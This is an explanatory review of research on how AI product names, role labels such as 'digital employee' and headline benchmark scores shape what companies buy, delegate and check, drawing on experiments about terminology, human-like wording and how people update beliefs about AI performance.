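# How AI product names and benchmark claims affect what companies buy, delegate and check

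## What is a capability label, and which company decisions could it affect?

A capability label is a name ("Copilot"), a role description ("digital employee") or a headline score ("49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0") that people take as information about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Developers attach labels to their systems at release, journalists repeat them, and companies that use the systems often add their own. These labels could affect which AI models companies buy, how much work they hand over and how many people they pay to check it, even if what the systems can actually do stays the same.

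Most managers and buyers have no technical training in AI. They can try a system before committing to it, but a proper trial takes time and reading a label takes seconds, so they usually see the label first. Researchers have found that labels make a difference in some settings but have found no effect in others.

### Feature names, role labels and headline scores

A feature name is the product name of a function or mode, such as "copilot", "agent" or "Autopilot". Some feature names have a fairly settled technical meaning. An AI agent is software that can act by itself in a digital environment, for example by sending a message or moving a file, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. A buyer who reads "agent" on a product page therefore has some reason to expect software that takes actions, but doesn't learn how often those actions are correct.

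A role label describes an AI system as the holder of a human role, such as an employee, a teammate or an intern. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) collects several from company publications, including Amazon's "intelligent teammates" and the "digital employees" on the payments team of the bank BNY Mellon. Sellers also turn role labels into feature names. In November 2026 the AI company Perplexity launched agents called Teammates. A user gives each one a role, such as monitoring bug reports, and gets the result back for review (Sugue, 2026, *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users*). CollectivIQ, a Boston software company, sells "Digital Direct Reports" for recruitment, project management and other office roles (Mitchell, 2026, *CollectivIQ launches AI workers for workplace roles*). These names are best treated as role labels because the human role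 might change how a manager handles the output.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare AI systems. The headline score is the benchmark figure that a developer puts first in a release announcement. A score looks more exact than a name, but it depends on the test conditions as well as the model. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for its new model on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar problems, in its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported 98.6% for the same model and benchmark. Franzen also pointed out that OpenAI had run the test with its own harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its actions, while rival models may have run under other configurations.

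Not every label fits the scheme. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing for that launch with "Welcome to the AGI era." OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. AGI is closest to a role label because it also compares software with human workers, but it names no particular job.

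### The labels in one release

Anthropic released two models on 9 November 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the accompanying product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, contain all three kinds of label.

The feature names are modest. "Fast mode" produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly and costs twice as much, at $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens, compared with the standard $8 and $40. (Developers measure use in tokens, which are fragments of text.) Someone who takes the name "fast mode" literally will be roughly right about what it does. "Claude Code", the name of Anthropic's programming tool, is similarly plain.

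The product page also uses something close to a role label when it calls Fable 5.2 "our strongest lead agent", since "lead" is a workplace word. To support the description, Anthropic says that in testing the model ran loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinated hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. Press coverage went a good deal further. The title of TechRadar's launch report, *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, uses a specific role label, since "staff" is a senior rank in many software companies.

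Fable 5.2's headline score is 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of coding by AI agents. The top row of the product page's results table compares this with 45.5% for Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The table lists thirteen other benchmarks, including AutomationBench, which covers business workflows. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on that test by 53.9% to 51.4%. For a company that wants to automate its invoicing, the AutomationBench result is probably more relevant than the coding score. Lower on the same page, Anthropic recommends that customers start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work.

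How much of this a lay reader learns depends on where they read about it. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026), a two-minute news story about the launch on a consumer technology site, reports the 49.1% score alongside the two lower scores and attributes it to Anthropic's own tests. It omits the AutomationBench result and the advice about Opus 5.5.

### From label to belief to decision

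A label changes what a company does only if it changes what somebody believes about the system, and that belief then changes what the company buys, what it delegates or how much human review it does. Delegation means handing a task to an AI system, with or without a person approving the result. Human review means a person checks the output before it takes effect.

When OpenAI launched Astra, it called the model its "most aligned" and told customers they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence". Franzen reported that OpenAI researcher Mia Glaese said at the briefing that she expected people to delegate much more complex work and direct it at a higher level. These are a seller's expectations, but they show that developers intend their descriptions to affect delegation as well as sales.

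Wiles and colleagues argue that a role label can change who seems responsible for a piece of work. A manager may treat a draft from a "tool" like a spreadsheet, as their own work to verify before signing. The same draft from an "employee" may feel like somebody else's work that the manager only supervises. On this account, the manager could check the "employee" draft less even if they think both drafts are equally reliable.

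A label may fail to change a buyer's beliefs, or may change them without affecting the decision. For example, a buyer may discount everything in a press release, or be impressed by it but tied to another supplier by contract. If a label changed the beliefs of one manager in five, and a quarter of those managers then acted differently, it would change the behaviour of one manager in twenty. An effect that small is hard to detect in a study of a few hundred people, but across a large economy it would add up to many decisions.

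A company may be right to change its behaviour in response to a label. Calibration is the match between how reliable people believe a system is and how reliable it is. If a company has been checking every line of output from a system that rarely errs, an accurate label could improve its calibration and save it money. A label is harmful when it changes people's beliefs about a system more than its performance justifies, or changes them for the wrong task.

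### Who makes each decision

Wiles and colleagues describe an imagined case that helps separate the decisions. A mid-sized firm sets up an AI agent in its finance department to handle supplier invoices, names it Heath Ledger and gives it a job title and monthly performance reviews. The agent extracts the amount and due date from each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and drafts an approval memo. It can route routine cases and ask for missing documents on its own, but it cannot release a payment until a human manager signs.

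In a large company, the decision to buy an AI system, or at least to switch a model on, often sits with technical administrators. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a September 2026 post for business customers, said that enterprise access was off by default, so an administrator had to enable it. Employees with access to several models then choose among them task by task. Developers' descriptions are relevant to that choice too. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for a customer's "hardest projects" and the cheaper Sol as the one for "everyday work".

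Someone else decided that Heath Ledger could route invoices but not pay them. This was a decision about what to delegate, which companies make partly through software controls. OpenAI lets organisations limit Astra to approved websites and applications and require a person's approval before consequential actions. It suggests that teams start with a narrow configuration and widen it over time. Within those limits, department heads and individual employees decide which tasks to hand over.

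The manager who signs the payment does the human review. That manager decides how carefully to read and whether to escalate, which means asking another person to check the work instead of approving it. Someone more senior normally makes the budget decision about review staffing, which is the number of people and hours the company assigns to checking. In a small business, one person may do all of this. Perplexity at first sold Teammates only to individual subscribers, so a single customer could buy the agent, give it a role and check its results.

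What these people have read beforehand is much less certain. An administrator who configures access has reason to read the product page and perhaps the system card, in which the developer reports a model's tests, limits and risks. A finance director may have seen a news story. The manager who signs off invoices may have read nothing from the developer, and may know the system only by what the employer calls it. In a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, Wiles and colleagues found that 31% worked where the leadership presented AI as employees or teammates, and 23% where AI agents appeared on organisational or workflow charts. Research on labels therefore has to cover the words companies use internally as well as those in launch announcements.

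### Why the effect of a label is hard to isolate

A new name usually comes with a new system. Fable 5.2 cost a fifth less than Fable 5.1, produced output up to 30% faster and scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 32.4% for the older model. If a company doubled its use of Anthropic's models the following month, the reason could be the new label, the lower price, the faster output or the better code. Statisticians call this problem confounding. Several possible causes changed together, so the increase alone cannot show which of them caused it.

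Confounding also arises within the companies that buy AI because, as Wiles and colleagues point out, organisations choose both the systems they deploy and how they describe them. In their survey, AI agents appeared on organisation charts most often in large firms and in technology and financial services, where managers were already more enthusiastic about AI. If those managers check AI output less, the reason could be the word "employee", but it could equally be better systems or their existing enthusiasm.

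Comparing Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2 would not isolate the effect of a name, even though they share one underlying model, because the products and customers also differ. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and offers Mythos only to organisations it has approved.

The better solution is to change only the label and keep the system or its output the same. The kinds of evidence below are ranked by how close they come to that.

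1. Experiments in which researchers hold the work fixed and change the name. Every manager reviews the same documents with the same errors, so a difference in checking cannot come from the documents. The "AI employee" experiment by Wiles and colleagues is of this kind.
2. Experiments in which researchers give managers information about AI ability and record what they intend to do. The researchers control who gets the information, so the cause is clear. But people do not always carry out their intentions, and a response to the content of a claim is hard to tell from a response to its wording.
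3. Market data, such as spending or use before and after a release. These record real purchases with real money. Name, price and ability mostly move together in them, and an analyst has to look for occasions when a label changed alone.
4. Company accounts of why a firm bought a system or cut staff. Executives know things that outsiders do not, but they seldom have a comparison case, and they may prefer an explanation that pleases investors.

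Ranking by realism nearly reverses the order. A manager in an online experiment risks nothing by missing an error, while a company that dismisses its reviewers bears the consequences. An experiment can show that a label can change behaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary firms.

### Statistical terms

Random assignment means that chance decides which participant sees which label. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used it in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* to study language that attributes human characteristics to AI. They gave people in the United States reading packets about AI and asked for their views before and after. Some participants read that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read a matching packet in which nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Because of the random assignment,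 the groups should have been alike, on average, in age, mood and prior liking for AI. A difference in how their views changed, if larger than chance would produce, would therefore have come from the wording. The study measured opinions, not company decisions.

The average effect is the difference between the groups' averages across everyone in the study, and a subgroup effect is the same difference within one set of participants. Wiles and colleagues detected no average effect of the "AI employee" label on their main outcomes, but they did find an effect among managers whose organisations put AI agents on their organisation charts. The subgroup result calls for more caution because it comes from roughly 290 of the 1,261 managers, spread over three versions of the experiment, so chance has more influence on it. The study also randomised the labels but not where managers worked, so those managers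 may have reacted differently because of the charts, company size or something else such firms have in common.

Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the FrontierCode score rose from 32.4% to 49.1%, an increase of 16.7 percentage points, or about 52% relative to the starting score. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds three times as large. In the subgroup of the "AI employee" experiment, managers who believed a tool had produced the drafts caught about 44% of the errors. The fall in error-catching from that level was 7 percentage points, or roughly 16%.

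A standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around their average. If reviewers find five of ten planted errors on average, and about two-thirds of them find between three and seven, the standard deviation is about two errors. A label that cut the average from five to four would have an effect of half a standard deviation. Researchers use this unit to compare studies that measured different things, such as errors found in one and trust on a seven-point scale in another.

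A finding of "no effect" is informative only if the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter. Hou and colleagues tested this by giving a separate group articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Those articles substantially shifted readers' opinions within a single session.

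## How do non-specialists read the words used for AI systems?

Journalists, officials and researchers call decision-making software by many names, including "algorithm", "computer program", "automated system" and "artificial intelligence". In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues tested whether the choice of name matters to laypeople. In their first experiment, 397 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, each saw one of ten terms, with no description of any system, and rated how far they agreed with statements using that term, such as "artificial intelligence is complex".

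The term used for a system explained 44% of the differences between people in how familiar the system seemed, and 36% of the differences in how easily they could picture it. It explained less of the differences in how competent (18%) and how complex (11%) the system seemed. "Artificial intelligence" seemed more complex than "automated system", and more competent than "algorithm", "machine learning" or "decision support system". The older terms "computer" and "computer program" also scored high on competence.

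The same people then judged how well their system would do thirteen tasks compared with a human, on a scale from 1 (worse) to 5 (better). The term made no detectable difference here. The largest gap between "artificial intelligence" and any other term was 0.14 points, compared with 1.73 points between identifying faces, which people thought machines did well, and diagnosing mental illness, which they did not. So people who saw the words "artificial intelligence" thought of something more competent, but didn't expect it to do any better at specific tasks. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human led people to think of all ten terms simply as "not a human".

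A second experiment, with 622 people, put six of the terms into two short workplace stories. The system assigned maintenance jobs in a factory in one story and evaluated a customer service employee from recorded calls in the other. Depending on the term, average trust on a seven-point scale ranged from 4.60 to 5.28 for assigning maintenance and from 2.48 to 3.67 for evaluating the employee, so even the least trusted term for maintenance scored higher than the most trusted term for evaluation. "Sophisticated statistical model" earned the most trust of the six for evaluating the employee and the least for assigning maintenance.

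These experiments favored finding an effect of the term, because participants had almost nothing else to go on and the researchers excluded anyone who could not recall which term they had seen. Langer and colleagues expect the effect to shrink when people also get specific information, such as that a system made accurate predictions in 95% of validation cases. A buyer reading a product page usually has some information of that sort.

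### Human-like wording and opinions about AI

Hou and colleagues gave people far more to read and asked much broader questions. They analysed responses from 815 people in the United States who had no background in computing. Most read seven or eight pages, adapted from three published articles, about either large language models or recommendation systems (software that suggests products or films).

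In the human-like version of one packet, a language model struggled with arithmetic and then suddenly had "an epiphany", while in the plain version its accuracy was low for a long time and then suddenly improved. The researchers counted only responses from readers who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly, so the result does not come from people who skipped the text.

The surveys before and after the reading covered five groups of attitudes:

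- who is responsible when the use of AI leads to harm
- whether humans might lose control of AI
- whether AI will replace doctors, teachers and other workers
- how far testing can make AI safe
- whether AI is good or bad for society

From the answers the researchers calculated thirteen outcomes, and compared the human-like and plain versions on each.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors for the comparison. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses account for the data, so it can provide evidence that there is no effect, which a conventional significance test cannot easily do. A factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the data were five times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it did. The researchers treated anything above 3 as moderate evidence and anything above 10 as strong.

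With the two technologies pooled, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes, by factors between 3.8 and 9.2, and was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. The evidence was weaker for each technology separately, favouring no effect on seven outcomes for language models and ten for recommendation systems. People who had read about language models in human-like terms also did not use detectably more human-like terms when they later wrote about a chatbot than people who had read the plain version.

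This null result may have occurred because opinions about AI are too settled for an hour's reading to shift, or because the survey was too blunt to detect a shift. The condition with risk-focused articles helps test these explanations. In it, 97 people read unedited excerpts about catastrophic dangers from AI and answered the same surveys. The table gives the average change in each group between the two surveys, on five-point scales. A positive number means a better opinion of AI's effect on society, more confidence in safety testing, or more worry about losing control.

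| What people read | AI's effect on society | Confidence in safety testing | Worry about losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Risk-focused articles | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

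The risk articles clearly lowered people's opinion of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and their confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37). The survey could therefore detect changes in these two opinions, but wording alone did not change them. On the question about society, the two language-model groups changed by exactly the same amount.

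The check is less reassuring for the other eleven outcomes, because the risk articles did not clearly change those either. On responsibility for harm, for instance, the result could mean that the wording has no effect or that nothing people read in an hour would change their views. Worry about losing control fell in every group (last column of the table), probably because the second survey included more extreme possibilities, such as humans being unable to turn AI off. It fell least among readers of the risk articles, so the articles may have worried them after all. The researchers tested that group only for change over time, and the result was inconclusive.

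Hou and colleagues set up their Bayes factors to look for effects of around an eighth of each scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. When they assumed effects half as large, only two of the seven language-model results still counted as moderate evidence for no effect. The experiment is good evidence that human-like wording has no large immediate effect on general opinions, but much weaker evidence against an effect of a tenth of a point.

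### Choosing between products

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) studied choices that were closer to a purchase than opinions about AI's effect on society are. They invented sixteen products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two online health services, and wrote two short pitches for each product, one using human-like language and one avoiding it. Each of the 954 participants saw all eight pairs, with the human-like pitch for one product and the plain pitch for its rival. Participants picked the product they would trust more for their own use, or the one they thought would give its users better output.

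Overall, people were no more likely to pick the product with the human-like pitch. The researchers tested four kinds of human-like language: words for thinking ("know", "believe"), independent action ("monitor", "choose"), biology ("neurons") and conversation ("tell"). Thinking words had some effect in the first of the two studies, where people picked the products described with them in 57% of choices about personal trust, compared with 50% for an even split.

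Even there, people's choices depended more on the product than on how it was described. In the pair of recommender systems, re-Commender and IntelliTrade, about 57% of people chose whichever was described with the thinking words, but 66% chose re-Commender, counting both versions of its description. Some participants explained that they had picked the lesser of two evils. Everyone had to choose one product from each pair, so the study cannot show whether human-like language makes people more willing to use AI at all.

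Hou and colleagues cite a similar null result from Dorsch and Deroy (2025), who found that labelling AI in cars as "trustworthy" or "reliable" had no overall effect on people's judgements.

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, kept the assistant's name the same and varied what it visibly did. They showed 270 Reddit users in the United States a page with an "AI Assistant" panel beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. For some people the panel contained only a summary of the post. For others it also contained topic tags and a fact-check. The heading stated whether the assistant had one function or three. About half the participants in each group also saw a box explaining why the assistant had produced its output.

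People who saw three functions correctly rated the assistant as more multifunctional. The researchers also measured how intelligent and human-like the assistant seemed, and how much people trusted its ability, integrity and benevolence (whether it seemed to have the user's interests at heart). With two features and six outcomes, they had twelve main effects to test. If neither feature had any effect and the tests were independent, the usual 5% threshold would still give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

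After the correction, only the effect on perceived multifunctionality remained statistically significant. The three-function display had seemed to raise perceived intelligence slightly, but the p-value rose from 0.043 to 0.172. The explanation box had seemed to raise perceived benevolence, but that p-value rose from 0.021 to 0.123. Small effects on either remain possible, because a study of 270 people could miss them.

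In an exploratory analysis, Mao and colleagues found that the display of three functions made more difference to people who scored higher on a 17-question test of AI knowledge. The assistant really did show three functions, so these people were reading the display more accurately rather than being more gullible.

### When a word changes what people do

Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) found that a single word can affect behaviour. In *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, they compared several terms, including "algorithm" and "chatbot". In their first study, 115 people said whose advice they would prefer when predicting stock prices and when measuring romantic attraction. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 568 people to a term and a task and measured how far participants followed the advice.

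The measure, Weight of Advice, is how far a person moves towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between their first guess and the advice. Someone who guesses that a share will cost $100, receives advice of $120 and settles on $110 has a weight of 0.5. People preferred the term "algorithm" and followed advice labelled "algorithm" more than advice labelled "chatbot". This held for both tasks, one about numbers and the other about feelings.

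Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use algorithms even when these predict better than humans. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments on the word "learning", with 1,167 participants and real incentives. In financial and healthcare tasks, participants used an algorithm more when it was labelled "learning" than when it had no such label. The label had a larger effect once the accuracy of the advice had improved beyond a threshold.

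"Algorithm" and "chatbot" may be two names for the same software, but calling a system "learning" is a claim that its predictions get more precise over time. Relying more on a system with this label is sensible only if that claim is true.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both beliefs and behaviour in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. Their study, run in November 2024, had 470 participants in the United States. Some watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, and the others watched no video. Participants then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

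People who watched the companion video gave language models an average rating of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference came from cognitive and emotional capacities. Almost nobody in any group thought language models have bodily experiences. The difference persisted when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers had drawn some conclusions of their own.

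However, average trust in the models' output was lower among people who had watched the companion video (4.31 out of seven) than among those who had watched the tool video (4.77). Sellers who call their software a teammate may expect the opposite.

In August 2025 the researchers repeated the study with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions using responses from a fictitious language model called Theta. Some responses were wrong, and some contradicted themselves. The companion video again raised people's estimate of the models' mental capacities. But people's answers agreed with Theta's between 74% and 77% of the time in all four groups, with no reliable difference between the groups.

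The machine video did make people more sceptical of Theta, but only when it contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had watched the video agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. This scepticism is useful because there was something wrong to notice. The result is also the closest that these experiments with the general public come to human review, although answering quiz questions in an online study is still very different from approving invoices.

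### Do labels move narrow judgements and leave general attitudes alone?

These results would be consistent if labels affect narrow judgements and choices about a particular product but not general attitudes to AI. Hou and colleagues asked about general attitudes and found almost no effect. Chacon and colleagues and the "learning" experiments tested whether people used particular advice, and found effects.

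The explanation fails as a general rule because the rest of the evidence does not fit it. Inie and colleagues asked people to make the kind of narrow product choice that wording should affect, and found no overall effect. In Chen and colleagues' study, the companion video changed what people believed about language models in general but not how often they went along with one particular model, which is the reverse of the predicted pattern.

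A word seems to mostly change the belief it directly describes, with less effect on questions less closely related to it. Displaying three functions changed how many functions people thought the assistant had, but did not reliably change how intelligent or trustworthy they found it. The term "artificial intelligence" led people to imagine a more competent system without raising their expectations for thirteen actual tasks. The word "companion" led people to attribute more of a mind to language models, but their use of the answers stayed about the same. In the study by Hou and colleagues, articles arguing that AI is dangerous and hard to make safe changed readers' views on those subjects, but did not clearly change their views on whether AI will replace doctors and teachers.

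This doesn't explain why people followed advice from an "algorithm" more than advice from a "chatbot", since neither word describes how good the advice is. A label may influence a choice most when the person has little other information. Someone deciding whether to follow a stock prediction usually has little way to judge the prediction itself, so the name of its source matters more. In contrast, participants in the study by Chen and colleagues could read Theta's reasoning and catch its contradictions, and those in the study by Inie and colleagues had a description of what each product did.

 

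This explanation fits the results, but it was formed after they were known. The experiments also differ in their tasks, participants and dates, and any of these might explain the disagreement instead. A proper test would vary both the label and the amount of other information in the same experiment. If the explanation is right, the label should have a large effect on people who see only a name and a much smaller effect on people who also see a record of the system's past errors.

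This account suggests that names should influence companies most early in a purchase, when a manager is looking at a list of unfamiliar products, and less after a trial. It also gives no reason to expect that grander names always help the seller. "Chatbot" fared worse than "algorithm", and people trusted a "companion" less than a "tool".

### "Agent", "reasoning" and "PhD-level"

Several words that now appear in launch announcements, including "agent", are hard to judge from these experiments. Inie and colleagues tested verbs that present software as acting independently, but they did not compare a product called an "agent" with the same product called an "assistant". A buyer might take "agent" to mean software that acts without approval, software that is more capable, or a newer chatbot, and these readings would affect delegation differently.

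The packets about language models in the study by Hou and colleagues come closer, because one of the three articles was OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its o1-preview model. The human-like version described "reasoning models" that "spend more time thinking", while the plain version described additional computation. But the plain version mentioned "enhanced reasoning functions", so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the word "reasoning".

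Both versions compared the model's results with those of PhD students on difficult science tasks and reported that it had solved 83% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, against 13% for earlier models. One comprehension question asked readers to identify the PhD comparison. Since everyone who read about language models saw these claims, the experiment cannot show how the claims affected them. Its null result applies to human-like wording and is not evidence that "PhD-level" has no effect.

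Comparing an AI system with PhD students on exam questions might lead people to expect it to do other things a PhD student can do, such as noticing that a question makes no sense. To find out, researchers would need to show one group the comparison and another group only the underlying test results. They could then ask both groups which tasks they would hand over to the system.

### What repeated exposure could change

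All of these experiments measured the effect of a brief encounter, but people see the words for AI systems repeatedly. If one article with human-like wording moved a reader's opinion by 0.02 points on a five-point scale, an experiment with 815 people would almost certainly not detect it. Twenty such articles would move the opinion by 0.4 points, as much as the risk articles did, if the effects added up. They might not, because readers may stop noticing a familiar phrase or see other descriptions that cancel it out.

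Past exposure also makes the null results harder to interpret. In the study by Hou and colleagues, 89% of participants had already used chatbots, and most had probably read many times that AI "thinks" or "understands". A few more pages of such language may add little to what they already believe. Comparing two packets cannot measure any effect that years of such language had before the experiment.

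Repeated use of a system could lower people's ratings of its mental capacities. In the second study by Chen and colleagues, some participants rated the mental capacities of language models before working with Theta's answers, and others rated them afterwards. Among those who had watched the companion video, the average rating for cognitive capacities was 5.83 before the task and 5.41 after it, so eight questions with an unreliable model undid part of the video's effect. Overall ratings of cognitive capacities were also lower in August 2025 (5.22) than in November 2024 (5.58), which the researchers suggest may be due to growing familiarity with the technology.

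An office worker may hear a system called a "digital colleague" and see its mistakes every day. To learn which has more influence, researchers could randomly assign teams different names for the same software and track how often people correct its work over several months.

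## What do people infer from a headline score?

A headline score usually comes from hard tasks, while managers mostly want to know about routine ones. Even if the test is sound and its answers weren't in the system's training data, someone who reads that an AI system did well on a graduate-level science exam still has to guess whether it can match invoices to purchase orders.

People rarely had to make guesses of this kind about older machines, because a calculator or a printer does a known job predictably. They do make them about each other, such as when they hire someone because of a degree. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI Performance* that people judge AI the same way, which they call "performance anthropomorphism". People can do this without believing that software thinks or feels, so it could occur even if human-like wording affects opinions as little as Hou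 and colleagues found.

### A model of ability borrowed from exams

Suppose a manager is judging an agent, human or AI, within one domain such as mathematics. The agent has an ability θ that the manager cannot observe, and each task has a difficulty δ that the manager can. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that the manager holds three beliefs about p(θ, δ), the chance of success:

1. At any given task, a more able agent is at least as likely to succeed as a less able one.
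2. No agent is more likely to succeed at a harder task than at an easier one.
3. Success at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success at an easy one. In symbols, p(θ′, δ′) / p(θ, δ′) ≥ p(θ′, δ) / p(θ, δ) whenever θ′ > θ and δ′ > δ. A matching inequality, with 1 − p in place of p, makes failure at an easy task stronger evidence of low ability than failure at a hard one.

In a hypothetical example, a strong agent gets an easy question right 95% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time, while a weak agent gets them right 70% and 10% of the time. The manager initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be strong or weak, then sees its result on one question and predicts its result on the other.

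| What the manager sees | Chance that the agent is strong | Predicted success on the other question |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the hard question | 86% | Easy question: 91%, up from 83% |
| Failure on the hard question | 31% | Easy question: 78%, down from 83% |
| Success on the easy question | 58% | Hard question: 39%, up from 35% |
| Failure on the easy question | 14% | Hard question: 17%, down from 35% |

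One failure on the easy question halves the manager's expectations for the hard one. A failure on the hard question does little damage.

To judge an AI system, the manager also needs some idea of which tasks are difficult for software. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people know this only vaguely, so they judge by what is difficult for humans. The reasoning in the table then works only to the extent that software and people fail on the same questions.

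### Predicting ChatGPT's marks in mathematics

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux had people answer 414 questions online from an international school mathematics test to measure how hard each question is for humans. ChatGPT got 82% of the same questions right, compared with 67% for the people, and its results did not correlate with how hard the questions were for people.

The researchers then paid other participants for accurate predictions of performance. Of these participants, 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. Each participant first estimated the chance of success on several questions. They then saw one true result, a success or a failure on an easy or a hard question, and revised an estimate for a different question.

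The average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right. But participants expected it to do better on questions that people find easy and worse on those they find hard, so they overestimated it on the easy questions and underestimated it on the hard ones. Their predictions explained 39% of the variation in human performance and 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. They did allow for some difference, since human difficulty affected their predictions about ChatGPT only about half as much as their predictions about people.

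Expectations also changed in line with the model. A success on a hard question raised them more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on a hard question lowered them less. The pattern was similar for people and for ChatGPT, and stronger after successes than after failures.

A high score on a difficult benchmark means the AI answered many hard questions correctly, so it should make people optimistic about easier work. This is an inference from Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, which showed participants one answered question, not a press release. The experiment also used the ChatGPT of 2024 and school mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to AI performance everywhere, or that relying on it is irrational. It is a reasonable starting point for judging an unfamiliar technology trained on human writing.

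The paper then models how such beliefs would affect a hypothetical company deciding whether to replace a worker with AI on an easy task, a hard task or both. Using AI for only one task may be the most profitable choice, but the company in the model never settles on it. If AI is clearly better than the worker at one task, the company concludes that AI has more ability and must be better at the other task too. As AI improves, the company adopts it later than it should and then uses it too widely, including on the task where the worker is still better. The paper has no data on real adoption.

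Dreyfuss and Raux also suggest that a more human-like system could encourage people to rely even more on the human model. If so, a role label such as "employee" might change how people interpret a score as well as who seems responsible for the work, though they did not test this.

### Beliefs that carry over from one task to the next

Companies increasingly use one AI system for many kinds of work, so employees' experience with it on one task may affect how they use it for the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used what appeared to be a single AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers had scripted its outputs, with a different fixed accuracy for each task. In each of 7,200 trials, the participant either accepted the output or acted independently.

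People carried some of their beliefs about the system's accuracy from one task to the next. Someone who finished one task believing that the system was 10 percentage points more accurate began the next believing it was 3 to 4 points more accurate. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict. Participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had set the accuracy for each task separately, and how well a product checks grammar might well indicate how well it plans travel. Still, this carry-over produces errors whenever a system's accuracy differs a lot between tasks.

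Within a task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction but at about half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an earlier belief with new evidence. Suppose an employee believes a system is 80% accurate, as firmly as if they had seen it get eight of ten cases right. The employee then sees ten more outputs, four of them correct. Bayes' rule combines the two sets into twelve correct out of twenty, or 60%. An employee who updates at half that rate ends up at 70% and carries part of the extra 10 points into the next task.

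These results seem to conflict with the mathematics experiment, where people inferred too much from a single answer. The explanation is probably that the evidence in the two studies differed in how closely it matched the task being judged. In the mathematics experiment, participants treated ChatGPT's success on a hard question as a special guide to its chances on an easier one, which it wasn't. Participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues saw repeated results from the task they were judging, which is much better evidence, but gave it too little weight.

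People delegated mainly according to how accurate they believed the system was, and these beliefs were often inaccurate. Among people with the same beliefs about the system, those who were more confident in their own ability relied on it less. The participants saw no benchmark scores, so the study cannot show how much a headline score changes people's initial belief. If a score does change that belief, a few visible mistakes won't fully correct it, because people update their beliefs slowly.

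### Repeated attempts and basic slips

Even if an AI system has a small error rate, the chance of at least one error grows with repeated use. A system with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get five in a row right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). A manager who thinks of the system as a person would assume after one correct answer that it will keep answering correctly, because a person who answers an easy question correctly can usually do so again.

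Strong results on hard problems don't rule out basic mistakes either. Before release, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had completed in earlier METR tests, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success to focus on. Most managers would expect an engineer who could solve those problems to follow instructions.

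### What a "27-hour" time horizon measures

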